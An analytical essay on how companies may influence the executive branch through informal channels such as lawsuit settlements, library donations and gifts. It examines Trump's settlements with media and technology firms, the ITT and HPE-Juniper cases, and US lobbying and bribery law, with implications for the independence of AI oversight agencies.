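# Informal channels of executive capture and the independence of AI oversight agencies

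## What regulatory capture is, and what changes when the target is the executive

In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit that Donald Trump had brought after it suspended his Facebook and Instagram accounts following the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Trump himself raised the suit when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dined at his Florida club in November 2024, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit* (Miller and Madhani, 2025). Trump signed the agreement in the Oval Office, according to the Benton Institute's *Meta to Pay $25 Million to Settle 2021 Trump Lawsuit*. By then he headed the executive branch, which enforces federal law against companies such as Meta.

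Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on those who make or enforce policy. Most writing about it looks at the inspectors, commissioners and rule-writers who deal with an industry day to day. Executive capture is capture of the person who commands the regulator, such as a president or minister, or of their close staff. An informal channel is a way of giving value to an official, or to something the official cares about, that is neither registered lobbying nor a regulated campaign contribution. Meta's payment, most of which went towards Trump's future presidential library, fits the definition of an informal channel. That does not show that Meta received anything in return. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the reported terms do not mention any official act in exchange.

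### From Stigler's market to a two-part test

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce, which no company has, by seeking cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed) or government-backed price-fixing. Cash is often the least attractive option, because every newcomer to the industry will claim a share.

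In Stigler's account, political parties supply regulation in return for "votes and resources". The resources can be campaign money, but a businessman can also run a fund-raising committee, or a company can give jobs to party workers. Voters seldom stop these exchanges because each of them loses too little from any one policy to make learning about it worthwhile. A few large firms that stand to gain a great deal from a single rule have a strong reason to organise. Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

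Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and they think his article overstated the power of business. Within a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and had imposed environmental rules that industry fought. They also find his evidence thin. Stigler had shown that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. Together with the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads, this accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Railway influence could explain this pattern, but so might a concern for safety alone, because hauls are also longer in thinly populated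 states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A policy that suits an industry is therefore weak evidence that the industry obtained it, and nearly every case of alleged favour to a president raises the same difficulty.

Later economists revised the model. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that a rational regulator balances consumers against producers, and so rarely gives an industry everything it wants. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated legislators from the officials who carry out their laws, a distinction that Stigler had mostly ignored. Fred McChesney studied politicians who threaten regulation to obtain payments from firms, a practice economists call rent extraction. The term "capture" also came to cover rules that are too weak, in addition to the rules that keep out new firms, which had interested Stigler.

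Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, condense this literature into a two-part test for capture. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry actors' influence on policymakers. A rule that benefits the public is therefore not capture even if a company lobbied for it, and neither is a bad rule that a government makes without industry influence. The outcome can lie in the content of a policy, in its enforcement (such as an exception for one company) or in the structure of the regulator (such as an agency that lacks the money to do its work).

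Both parts are hard to establish. Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for AI regulation from the experts they interviewed, and people who disagree about the goal will disagree about whether an outcome is bad. The second part requires evidence that influence caused the outcome. When interviewed in January and February 2024, most of the experts did not think US AI policy amounted to capture, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The same test applies to executive capture, so a gift to a president, however large, does not satisfy either part by itself.

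### The chain of command

A government scientist who tests products works at the bottom of a chain of command. The president appoints the head of a department, usually with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss that person. The department head supervises the heads of the agencies inside the department. An agency head decides what the testers work on and how many testers there are, and often has a say in whether their findings are made public. The US centre that tests AI models is part of such a chain, inside the Commerce Department.

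A company that wants gentler treatment from an oversight agency can try to influence the agency's testers, perhaps with technical advice or the prospect of a better-paid job. If it wins over the president instead, it doesn't have to contact the agency. The president might tell the department head to drop a case, but an order may not be necessary, because a department head who has seen the president praise the company can guess what the president would like. The department head might then leave a vacancy at the agency unfilled or delay clearing a report. The testers may follow every ethics rule and never learn that the company gave anybody anything. Gift bans for agency staff, records of their meetings and limits on their later employment would not reveal the influence.

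Influence over the president also reaches further. The president oversees the officials who award contracts, grant export licences and bring competition cases, so a company with that influence could in principle benefit in several areas at once. But many others, including the company's rivals, also seek the president's favour, and the president has voters to please, so Peltzman's argument about balancing applies with some force. The president's power is also limited because Congress writes the statutes and budgets, courts can overturn orders, and Congress has put some regulators under commissions whose members serve fixed terms, partly to weaken the president's control over them.

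Stigler saw part of this. He thought that preaching to the commissioners, "or to the people who appoint the commissioners", was a waste of effort as long as the political support behind a commission stayed the same. Wei and colleagues count White House offices among the policymakers whom industry can influence directly, so their framework can include executive capture. But their interviewees talked mostly about Congress, and when they brought up meetings and private dinners, they were worried about what companies were telling legislators.

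### What US law counts as lobbying

U.S. lobbying law covers a company's dealings with the president up to a point. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, lists the president as a "covered executive branch official", together with the vice president, the staff of the Executive Office and the senior appointees who run departments. It defines a lobbying contact as any spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about a law, a rule, an executive order, a federal programme or policy, a contract or licence, or a nomination that needs Senate approval. A chief executive who calls the president to ask for looser AI rules therefore makes a lobbying contact.

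The duty to register depends on how much time people spend on lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and, over a three-month period, spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company must register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it, or is expected to pay it, more than $3,500 a quarter, a threshold also given in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by the federal audit office, GAO.

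Few chief executives spend a fifth of their working time lobbying. The House guidance gives the example of a defence contractor whose chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract renewal with a Pentagon official. The chief executive is not a lobbyist, but the contractor has already registered because of its other staff. It must therefore include the cost of the trip, such as the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, in its quarterly lobbying expenses, which it rounds to the nearest $10,000. A ten-minute telephone call to the president would add too little to change the rounded total, and a company with no lobbyists on its staff would have nothing to file.

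Most career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the permanent civil service, are not covered officials under the Act, so a company can talk to the career manager of a testing laboratory without making a lobbying contact. The Act also exempts a company's discussions of an investigation with officials of the agency conducting it, but the wording of that exemption does not obviously extend to a call to the president about the same case.

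The more basic limit is that the Act defines lobbying as communication, so no payment counts as lobbying, however large. Registered companies and their lobbyists must still report twice a year on campaign contributions, payments for events that honour officials, and donations to presidential libraries. These reports make some informal giving public some months after it happens, but only when the giver has registered.

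### Where informal channels end and other kinds of influence begin

The November dinner in Florida shows how close informal contact can come to lobbying. Trump was then president-elect, and the Act's list of covered officials includes the president but not a president-elect. Miller and Madhani report that the subject was a private lawsuit, which is not on the Act's list of subjects either. If Zuckerberg had gone to the White House three months later and asked for a change in technology policy, he would have made a lobbying contact, though he probably would not have needed to register.

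Campaign contributions help a candidate or party win an election, and federal law limits many of them and requires their disclosure. Meta's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural committee is an informal channel because it came after the election, when it could no longer help him win. Even specialists confuse the two. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's political campaign, but Meta's contribution appears to be the inaugural donation.

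The bargain distinguishes bribery from capture. Most bribery laws require proof of a quid pro quo, an exchange of a benefit for a specific official act. The same cheque to the same library could be lawful or criminal depending on what the two sides had agreed, which outsiders rarely see. Stigler's boundary case was the politician who is also a lawyer. Companies need lawyers anyway, so they can hire the politician's firm and pay real fees for real work. The politician benefits even if no law forbids the fee, whereas "a physician would have to be given bribes rather than patronage".

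The revolving door is the movement of people between industry and government. The reward is a job, usually before or after the official's time in office. Wei and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which companies sometimes pay for posts inside government, including positions for technical staff in congressional offices. The office gets a worker it could not otherwise afford, which benefits the person who runs it and places an industry-funded adviser near the decision, although the company has neither hired an official nor given one a gift. Wei and colleagues classify this as part of the revolving door, but it could equally be classed as an informal channel.

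### How two studies classify these channels

Two studies have tried to list the ways AI companies influence policy, and neither covers everything described so far. Wei and colleagues identified 15 mechanisms from the literature and asked about them in interviews with 17 experts from government, research and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms) came up as important in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important mechanism at the time, and a fifth expected them to become one.

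That category includes both campaign contributions and personal gifts for officials or their staff. Wei and colleagues also put bribes in it, but leave them out of the analysis because they consider them less relevant to the United States. Some of the most telling details concern favours too small or vague for the ethics rules. One think-tank executive had been to "dinners where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", and another expert mentioned speaking invitations, which confer status but don't count as gifts.

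Birhane and colleagues built a longer list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They class bribery as a way of evading the law and corporate sponsorship of events as a way of shaping public debate. They put private meetings in a separate category from lobbying.

| Way of giving value | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contribution | Donations and gifts | Political contributions |
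| Personal gift to an official | Donations and gifts | No separate category |
| Bribe | Left out of the analysis | Bribery |
| Sponsorship of an event | No separate category | Corporate sponsorship of events |
| Gift to a library or other favoured project | No separate category | No separate category; might pass as a political contribution |
| Settlement of an official's own lawsuit | No category | No category |

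Both lists also cover only companies' influence on governments. They include threats that companies make against governments, but not threats that officials make against companies.

The figure of 249 is uncertain, partly because the totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers included. They picked 25 for their coverage of capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The last search period, January to March 2025, includes the week of the Meta settlement, but a payment over a suspended social media account would probably not have counted as news about AI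 regulation.

Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their counts show how often reporters described a mechanism. The interviews are similarly limited. They show how many experts in a non-random sample thought a mechanism mattered, at a time when the United States had hardly any AI rules to enforce. Neither study measures how much money or other value passed to officials, or compares what officials decided with what they would have decided without it.

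## Settlements as a way of paying

Between December 2024 and September 2025, five media and technology companies paid more than $90 million in total to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought as a private person. Any favour to the companies in return would have to come separately from the settlement. A second kind of settlement ends a case that the government has brought against a company, on terms that the president or senior appointees have influenced. This kind of settlement can itself be the favour, and any payment the company made for it would be separate.

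### Trump's five suits

| Company and date | Trump's claim | Sum | Destination | Before the federal government at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, December 2024 | Defamation by a presenter | $15 million, plus $1 million in legal fees | Presidential library | Broadcast licences of its stations |
| Meta, January 2025 | Censorship, by suspending his accounts | $25 million | $22 million to the library | Competition suit over Instagram and WhatsApp |
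| X, February 2025 | Censorship, by suspending his account | About $10 million | $8 million to Trump, reportedly for the library | Securities suit against its owner, Elon Musk |
| Paramount, July 2025 | Deceptive editing of a CBS interview | $16 million, including legal fees | Library, after fees | Approval of an $8 billion merger |
| YouTube, September 2025 | Censorship, by suspending his account | $24.5 million | $22 million towards a White House ballroom | Two competition cases against its parent, Google |

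The New Republic's *Trump Library Saga Takes Dark Turn* reports that experts called the suits against Paramount, Meta, X and ABC weak and likened the settlements to extortion payments. That is too sweeping for ABC, because a careful lawyer could have advised it to settle. Presenter George Stephanopoulos had said on air that a jury found Trump liable for rape, when it had found him liable for sexual abuse. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2024, and ABC settled just after a judge ordered Trump and Stephanopoulos to give sworn testimony before trial.

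The three suits over suspended accounts were much weaker. The First Amendment restrains the government, and Meta, X and YouTube are private companies. Trump's lawyers argued that Democratic politicians had pressed the platforms so hard that the companies were acting for the state. A federal judge rejected that argument in May 2022 and dismissed the case against Twitter, as X was then called. X had won in the lower court but paid about $10 million to settle while Trump's appeal was pending. The suits against Meta and YouTube rested on the same theory.

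Meta's motive is open to dispute. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Friends and Influence POTUS* describes the payment as made "in hopes of better relations and lighter regulation", but offers no evidence of what the company's managers were thinking. Meta's vice-president for public policy, Rice (2026), told members of Congress that the $22 million was "strictly for the purpose of settling the pending claims". The administration did not drop its competition case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission took the case to trial less than three months after the settlement, and a judge ruled for Meta that November. Google was also in court with the Justice Department over its advertising business in the month YouTube settled. As for X, Musk had already spent almost $300 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2025),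 so another $10 million is very unlikely to have changed their relationship.

The settlement money is hard to trace. The first library fund was set up a week after the ABC settlement, and Florida dissolved it in September 2025 because it had not filed an annual report. By then a second body, the Donald J. Trump Presidential Library Foundation, existed with much the same purpose. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 lists $56.5 million from Meta, ABC and Paramount, with the net proceeds going to the foundation, and $8 million from X with no destination. *Warren Letter to Trump Library Foundation re Financial Disclosures* (Warren, 2026) compares these figures with the foundation's October 2025 filing, which reported $50 million in revenue and nearly $7 million in spending. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues concluded that between $13.5 million and $21.5 million was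 missing or had gone on unexplained expenses.

Some of that gap probably has an ordinary explanation. The $56.5 million appears to be the total before lawyers and other plaintiffs took their share. X says it paid $10 million to a group of plaintiffs that included Trump, which may explain why he disclosed only $8 million. *Warren, Blumenthal, Stansbury Press Trump on Missing Millions* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reports ABC as saying that Trump's lawyers were still asking in March 2026 for permission to release its money from escrow (an account held by a third party until conditions are met). The foundation would therefore not have had that money in October 2025. None of this explains the roughly $6 million that the foundation listed as "other" spending, and the companies say they don't know what became of their payments or won't discuss it.

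### Paramount and Skydance, by date

Paramount's settlement has attracted the most suspicion because the company needed a decision from the Trump administration within weeks. Paramount, which owned the CBS network, agreed in July 2024 to merge with Skydance Media, a film company run by David Ellison. CBS owns local television stations, so the merger needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. The commission accepted the applications for review on 6 September 2024.

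In October CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the election, and showed two different versions of one of her answers. The Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, complained to the FCC on 16 October that this was "news distortion". Trump sued CBS at the end of the month for $10 billion and later raised the claim to $20 billion. In December the law firm cited the interview when it asked the FCC to attach conditions to the merger.

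Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Carr revived the complaint, which his predecessor had dismissed. Axios' *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million* (2025) reports that CBS quickly handed over unedited transcripts. In March CBS and Paramount asked the court to throw out Trump's suit as an "affront to the First Amendment", according to Screen Daily. The FCC's informal 180-day deadline for reviewing the merger passed in May without a decision. Paramount announced its settlement at the start of July. It did not apologise, but it promised to publish transcripts of *60 Minutes* interviews with presidential candidates.

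On 22 July Skydance gave the FCC written commitments to end diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for two years to review complaints of bias. The same day, Trump wrote that he expected another $20 million in advertising or public service announcements from the new owners. Axios' *Paramount "side deal" drama* (2025) reports that Paramount had already denied that its settlement included any such provision. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one, and the deal closed on 7 August.

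Everyone involved in the decision denies that the lawsuit and the merger were connected. Paramount (2025) told three senators that the lawsuit was "completely separate from, and unrelated to" the merger. Skydance (2025) wrote that it was not a party to the settlement, and that the merger agreement let Paramount settle suits of up to $50 million without its consent. Carr repeatedly said that the review and the lawsuit were unrelated, according to Communications Daily's *CBS Reaches 16 Million Settlement With Trump* (2025). An internet company opposing the merger tried to bring Trump's lawsuit into the proceedings, but the FCC refused because the matter was "unrelated to our review", according to a footnote in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

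*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2025) is the dissent published with the order, in which Gomez, the Democratic commissioner who voted against the merger, accuses the FCC of having "used its vast power to pressure Paramount" into settling. She does not describe how the FCC applied any such pressure, and she presumably was not party to any private talks between Carr, Paramount and the White House. The public sequence of events fits her reading, but it also fits one in which the FCC wanted the promises about news coverage and diversity that Skydance made on 22 July, and would have approved the merger on those terms whether or not Paramount had paid Trump. The order cites Skydance's commitment to "viewpoint diversity" as a benefit of the deal.

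### How much of a payment can the suit explain?

Companies settle weak suits every day, and a payment becomes suspicious only when it is larger than the suit can account for. A rough test puts a ceiling on the ordinary reasons to pay:

payment explained by the suit = (chance of losing × likely award) + cost of defending it

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit, that a loss would cost $50 million, and that fighting to the end would cost $4 million in lawyers' fees. Settling the suit is then worth up to $5 million to the company (2 per cent of $50 million is $1 million, plus the $4 million). If it pays $16 million, the suit does not account for the other $11 million. Suppose the company also has a merger waiting for approval that is worth $500 million to its owners. The extra $11 million pays for itself if it raises the chance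 of approval by 2.2 percentage points, because 2.2 per cent of $500 million is $11 million. The company needs only a vague sense that the president will be less hostile, not a promise, so a payment like this can make commercial sense without the quid pro quo that bribery law requires.

The result depends heavily on the chance of losing and the size of the award, and outsiders have to guess both. With the same $4 million in costs, a 24 per cent chance of losing $50 million would justify the whole $16 million. So would a 0.06 per cent chance of losing the full $20 billion that Trump demanded from Paramount. Hardly any lawyer would expect an award of that size to survive an appeal, but a board that remembers large jury verdicts may not treat the risk as zero.

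Several innocent explanations could also account for the remainder. A suit that survives a motion to dismiss reaches discovery, in which each side must hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. A news organisation may fear this more than the verdict, because its journalists' private messages would become evidence and might be published. The company may also fear a particular jury. Trump sued CBS in Texas, a state he had carried easily. And the payment may cover more than the suit. Paramount's release extended to all of Trump's claims over CBS News reporting up to the date of settlement, including a separate defamation suit he had threatened. The company told shareholders that litigation is costly, unpredictable and distracting for managers, which is true of most lawsuits.

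The formula understates the remainder because it leaves out two other considerations. A company that pays one weak claim invites others, so broadcasters and newspapers usually have a reason to fight suits they would win. Shareholders can also sue directors who overpay, a risk Paramount says it weighs whenever it considers a settlement. A board that pays well above the suit's value despite both risks probably has another reason to settle.

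Most legal opinion held that the suit against Paramount was weak. Screen Daily reports that legal experts said it lacked merit, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation called it "entirely frivolous and unconstitutional". If they were right, fear of losing explains little of the $16 million, and most of it must be explained by fear of discovery, the threatened second suit or the merger. Observers at the time mostly pointed to the merger. Bloomberg Government's *Paramount Settles Trump's '60 Minutes' Suit for $16 Million* (2025) noted that the settlement was "widely viewed as critical" to winning approval. By the same reasoning, fear of losing explains more of the settlement at ABC, where the claim was stronger, and little of the one at X, which had already won once.

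The test concerns only the company's reasons for paying, so a large remainder does not prove that an official noticed the payment or acted on it. Officials may also be grateful for a payment with a small remainder. ABC, for example, might have paid a fair amount for its presenter's mistake and still have improved its standing with the incoming president.

### ITT and the Republican convention

When the government sues a company and then settles, the company's reasons are usually clear, and suspicion falls on the government's. The best-known American example involved International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a conglomerate that had bought hotel, car hire and insurance businesses. In 1969 the Justice Department under President Richard Nixon sued to undo three of its acquisitions, including the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. Richard McLaren, who ran the antitrust division, wanted the Supreme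 Court to rule on conglomerate mergers.

The department settled in July 1971. ITT could keep Hartford, the most valuable of the three, if it sold several smaller businesses, including the Avis car-hire company. McLaren said he had changed his mind after being advised that losing Hartford would badly damage ITT's finances and harm its shareholders. That month the Republican Party chose San Diego for its 1972 convention, and ITT's Sheraton hotel chain pledged money to the city's bid, reportedly up to $400,000. ITT said it had committed less, and that the money was ordinary promotion for a new hotel there.

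On 29 February 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published a memo dated June 1971 and attributed to Dita Beard, an ITT lobbyist. The memo, addressed to the head of ITT's Washington office, stated that "our noble commitment has gone a long way" towards settling the merger cases as the company wished, and ended with a request to destroy it. ITT staff shredded papers there after Anderson's reporter made inquiries. Beard at first seemed to accept the memo as hers but later called it a forgery. Experts never conclusively settled the question. The Republicans later moved their convention to Miami Beach.

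Richard Kleindienst, who had been involved in the cases as deputy attorney general, was awaiting Senate confirmation as attorney general when he falsely testified that the White House had not pressed him over ITT. Nixon had telephoned him on 19 April 1971 and ordered him to drop an appeal in one of the three cases. Kleindienst resisted, Nixon relented within days, and the appeal went ahead. In May 1974 Kleindienst pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to testify fully before the Senate, and received a suspended sentence of a month in jail and a $100 fine. A jury also convicted Ed Reinecke, the lieutenant governor of California, of perjury over when he had told the attorney general about the pledge, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because too few senators had been present when he testified.

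No court found that ITT had bought its settlement, and the Watergate special prosecutors did not charge anyone with bribery over it. Nixon's White House said that he had intervened because he disliked McLaren's campaign against big companies, and that he had not known about the pledge. The timing partly supports this account, since he made the call about three months before San Diego won the convention. But Nixon ordered the appeal dropped without involving the lawyers who had built the case, and the public learned of the order only in October 1973, when the press reported what Kleindienst had told the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox.

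### The Tunney Act and its test in 2025

Senator John Tunney of California wanted such settlements brought "into the full light of day", and Congress passed the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act, usually called the Tunney Act, in 1974. It applies when the Justice Department asks a court to make a civil antitrust settlement a binding judgment. The department must publish the terms at least 60 days before they take effect, explain their likely effect on competition, describe the alternatives it considered, and answer public comments. The company must disclose all contacts with any federal official about the settlement, except contacts with the Justice Department made only by its lawyers in the case. The judge must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest.

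The sale of Juniper Networks tested the Act harder than any case before it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper, a rival maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to block the purchase, because the two companies and Cisco together had more than 70 per cent of the US market for large organisations' wireless networks. The parties settled in June 2025, less than two weeks before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes the settlement in unusual detail, because twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened and obtained documents and sworn testimony.

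HPE hired three advisers with connections in the new administration. William Levi had helped choose candidates for the Justice Department's senior posts. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who became head of the antitrust division. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the vice-president. In April 2025 HPE proposed to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor and added an "Invest in America" plan that promised more than $70 billion of investment in the United States over five years. The plan supported a policy the president cared about but had no bearing on competition in wireless networks.

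Slater's staff rejected the offer and asked HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business. Roger Alford, one of her deputies, testified that she "objected vehemently" to including the investment plan in a merger settlement. He also said she had told him that Davis threatened, in a telephone call, to destroy her job if she did not approve the deal. Another deputy, William Rinner, said in a speech on 4 June, "We do not plan to hash out merger settlements over martinis."

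HPE then bypassed them and went to more senior officials. On 18 June its legal chief and Levi met Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff. Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, took over the negotiations. The settlement filed in court on 27 June required HPE to license the software and to sell Instant On, a product line with about 0.1 per cent of the market. It did not include the investment plan, and HPE says there was no side deal. The department fired Alford and Rinner a month later for "insubordination", and Slater resigned in February 2026.

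HPE says it appealed to the leadership because Slater and another official had seemed to support a deal in April, the division then kept changing its position, and the staff ignored the merger's benefits for national security. Intelligence officials did back the company, and there are signs that the division's own staff had advised against suing in 2024. There is evidence of hired access and a promise of investment, but not of a payment to any official or to an official's private project.

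Judge Casey Pitts found that both sides had broken the Tunney Act. HPE did not disclose Schwartz's conversations with Justice Department leaders, or meetings with senior officials from the CIA and the Defense Department. The government told the public that its only alternative was a trial, although it had also considered a much larger sale of assets, the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices. Pitts nevertheless approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He reasoned that the omissions had done no lasting harm because the states had uncovered the missing facts, and that the Act did not allow him to reject a settlement only because of how the parties had reached it.

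Pitts compared the settlement with what was likely to happen without it. The government might have lost at trial, because the merged company would hold about 27 per cent of the market, below the 30 per cent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal. It might also have dropped the case, which the Act does not prevent. He wrote that the merger might well reduce competition, but that a weak remedy was better than none.

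This reasoning makes the court weakest when the executive most wants to help a company, because an administration ready to abandon a case can leave the judge to choose between a poor settlement and nothing. Legal experts quoted in Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the Act still had any practical effect, while the law professor Shubha Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, took the ruling as evidence of its "continued viability". The Act did produce the kind of record that the ITT affair lacked for years, but most of it came from the states, which had to ask permission to join the case and spend months on it. The Act also covers only antitrust judgments, so it would not have applied to the FCC's approval of Paramount's merger and would not apply to an agency's settlement of a case about AI safety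 rules.

### Bank money for third parties

Republicans had accused Barack Obama's administration of misusing government settlements in a different way. After the financial crisis, his Justice Department settled with large banks over the mortgage securities they had sold. The 2014 agreements with Citigroup and Bank of America required part of the money to go towards helping consumers, and the banks could meet some of that requirement only by donating to housing-counselling agencies and legal-aid funds. Bank of America's donations were small compared with its total settlement of more than $16 billion.

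Critics in the House of Representatives called the arrangement a slush fund. They argued that Congress decides how to spend public money, and that the department was steering money that would otherwise have reached the Treasury to groups it liked. They also objected that a dollar of donations could earn a bank more than a dollar of credit. Emails that House Republicans released in 2017 showed officials discussing how to word the Citigroup terms so that the bank could not choose a conservative legal foundation. Defenders replied that the money went to organisations helping people hurt by the mortgage crisis, and that it is often impossible to identify or compensate every victim individually in a settlement.

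The emails are decent evidence that political preference influenced who received the money. They don't show that the banks got easier terms by giving to favoured groups, or that the president or the department's officials benefited personally. In this respect the bank settlements were further from executive capture than ITT's pledge to the president's party, although both involved a private payment that Congress never approved.

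Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, banned most settlement payments to third parties in 2017. Merrick Garland lifted the ban under Joe Biden in 2022, and Pam Bondi restored it in February 2025, on the principle that settlement money should go to victims or to the Treasury. Bondi's order applies to the Justice Department's own cases, not to suits Trump brought as a private citizen. That September, YouTube settled one of those suits by agreeing to send $22 million to a non-profit raising money for his ballroom.

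## Gifts to officials, their projects and their families

YouTube paid $22 million toward the White House ballroom to settle a lawsuit, but most of the ballroom's donors simply gave money. A gift is a transfer of something valuable for less than its market value. US federal rules on gifts depend mainly on the recipient, and they are strictest for the people with the least power.

| Who receives the gift | Example | Federal limit on its size |
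|---|---|---|
| Agency staff, including cabinet secretaries | Meals and ski trips from oil companies | $20 an occasion and $50 a year from one source |
| The president personally | A watch or a painting | None, though the president must disclose larger gifts once a year |
| A public building or legacy project | The White House ballroom, a presidential library | None |
| The business of a president's family | Overpriced purchases of its products | None |

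Bribery law applies to all four rows, whatever the size of the gift, but prosecutors have to prove much more than the gift itself.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The main federal bribery statute, section 201 of the criminal code, covers two offences. Bribery is corruptly giving or taking anything of value in return for influence over an official act, and carries up to 15 years in prison. An illegal gratuity is a reward given "for or because of" an official act. It requires no bargain and can be thanks for a decision the official would have made anyway, so it is easier to prove. The maximum sentence is two years.

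The two offences also differ in who must receive the gift. An official can commit bribery even if the money goes to "any other person or entity", such as a relative or a charity, but breaks the gratuity rule only by taking the gift "personally". A company that sends a thank-you cheque to a president's favourite building project has therefore probably committed no offence, unless prosecutors can show that the two sides struck a bargain.

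A corrupt bargain is hard to prove even when an official has taken cash, because the money can be described as a loan or a purchase. In the Teapot Dome scandal, Albert Fall, President Warren Harding's interior secretary, leased the navy's oil reserves without competitive bids in 1922. Harry Sinclair's company got Teapot Dome in Wyoming, and Edward Doheny's got Elk Hills in California. A few months earlier, Doheny's son had brought Fall $100,000 in cash in a black bag. Doheny called it a loan to an old friend from their prospecting days. Sinclair gave Fall's son-in-law more than $200,000 in government bonds, which the family described as payment for a one-third share of Fall's ranch. Fall first told senators that he had borrowed the $100,000 from the owner of *The Washington Post*, who denied it.

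In 1929 a jury convicted Fall of taking Doheny's money as a bribe, and he went to prison. The next year another jury acquitted Doheny of giving it. The verdicts are less contradictory than they look, because each jury had to decide what one man intended, and Doheny may have persuaded his jury that he was helping a friend. Fall also had a respectable argument for the leases, that wells on neighbouring land were draining the navy's oil. The Supreme Court had already cancelled both leases in civil suits in 1927. In the Elk Hills case, it ruled that the government did not need to show that the payment met the criminal definition of a bribe.

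The Supreme Court made criminal cases harder still in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), a case about tennis tickets, luggage and meals for Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy. It held that prosecutors must connect a gift to a particular official act. If a chip company that wants an export licence gives a $5,000 watch to the cabinet secretary who oversees licensing, the watch is not a criminal gratuity if the company gives it only because the secretary will make many decisions that matter to it. The Court reasoned that otherwise a sports team that gave the president a replica jersey on a White House visit would be committing a crime. Under this rule, a company can buy general goodwill, which is the usual purpose of an informal channel.

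Suppose instead that the secretary, in return for the watch, arranges a meeting between the company and the licensing office. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not, by itself, an "official act". Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his food supplement. The justices worried that a broader definition would make it a crime for politicians to help constituents who had given them money. Prosecutors must now show that the official made a decision, agreed to make one or pressed another official to make one. Under that test, it would be hard to prosecute a president for praise that a subordinate took as a hint.

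*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned James Snyder, who was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought about $1.1 million of refuse trucks from a local dealer. The dealer later paid him $13,000, which he said was for consulting. Prosecutors charged him under section 666 of the federal criminal code, which covers state and local officials. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this law forbids bribes but not rewards that an official accepts after an act without having agreed to them beforehand. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the prosecutors' reading could criminalise small tokens of thanks to teachers and other public workers, and that states and cities can set their own gift rules. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the law covers officials who mean to be "rewarded" as well as influenced.

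The gratuity offence still applies to federal officials, because *Snyder* did not change section 201. The ruling matters most for governors, mayors and state regulators, including those who enforce state AI laws. A company and a governor with an unspoken agreement can now delay the payment until after the decision, and federal prosecutors would have to prove that agreement.

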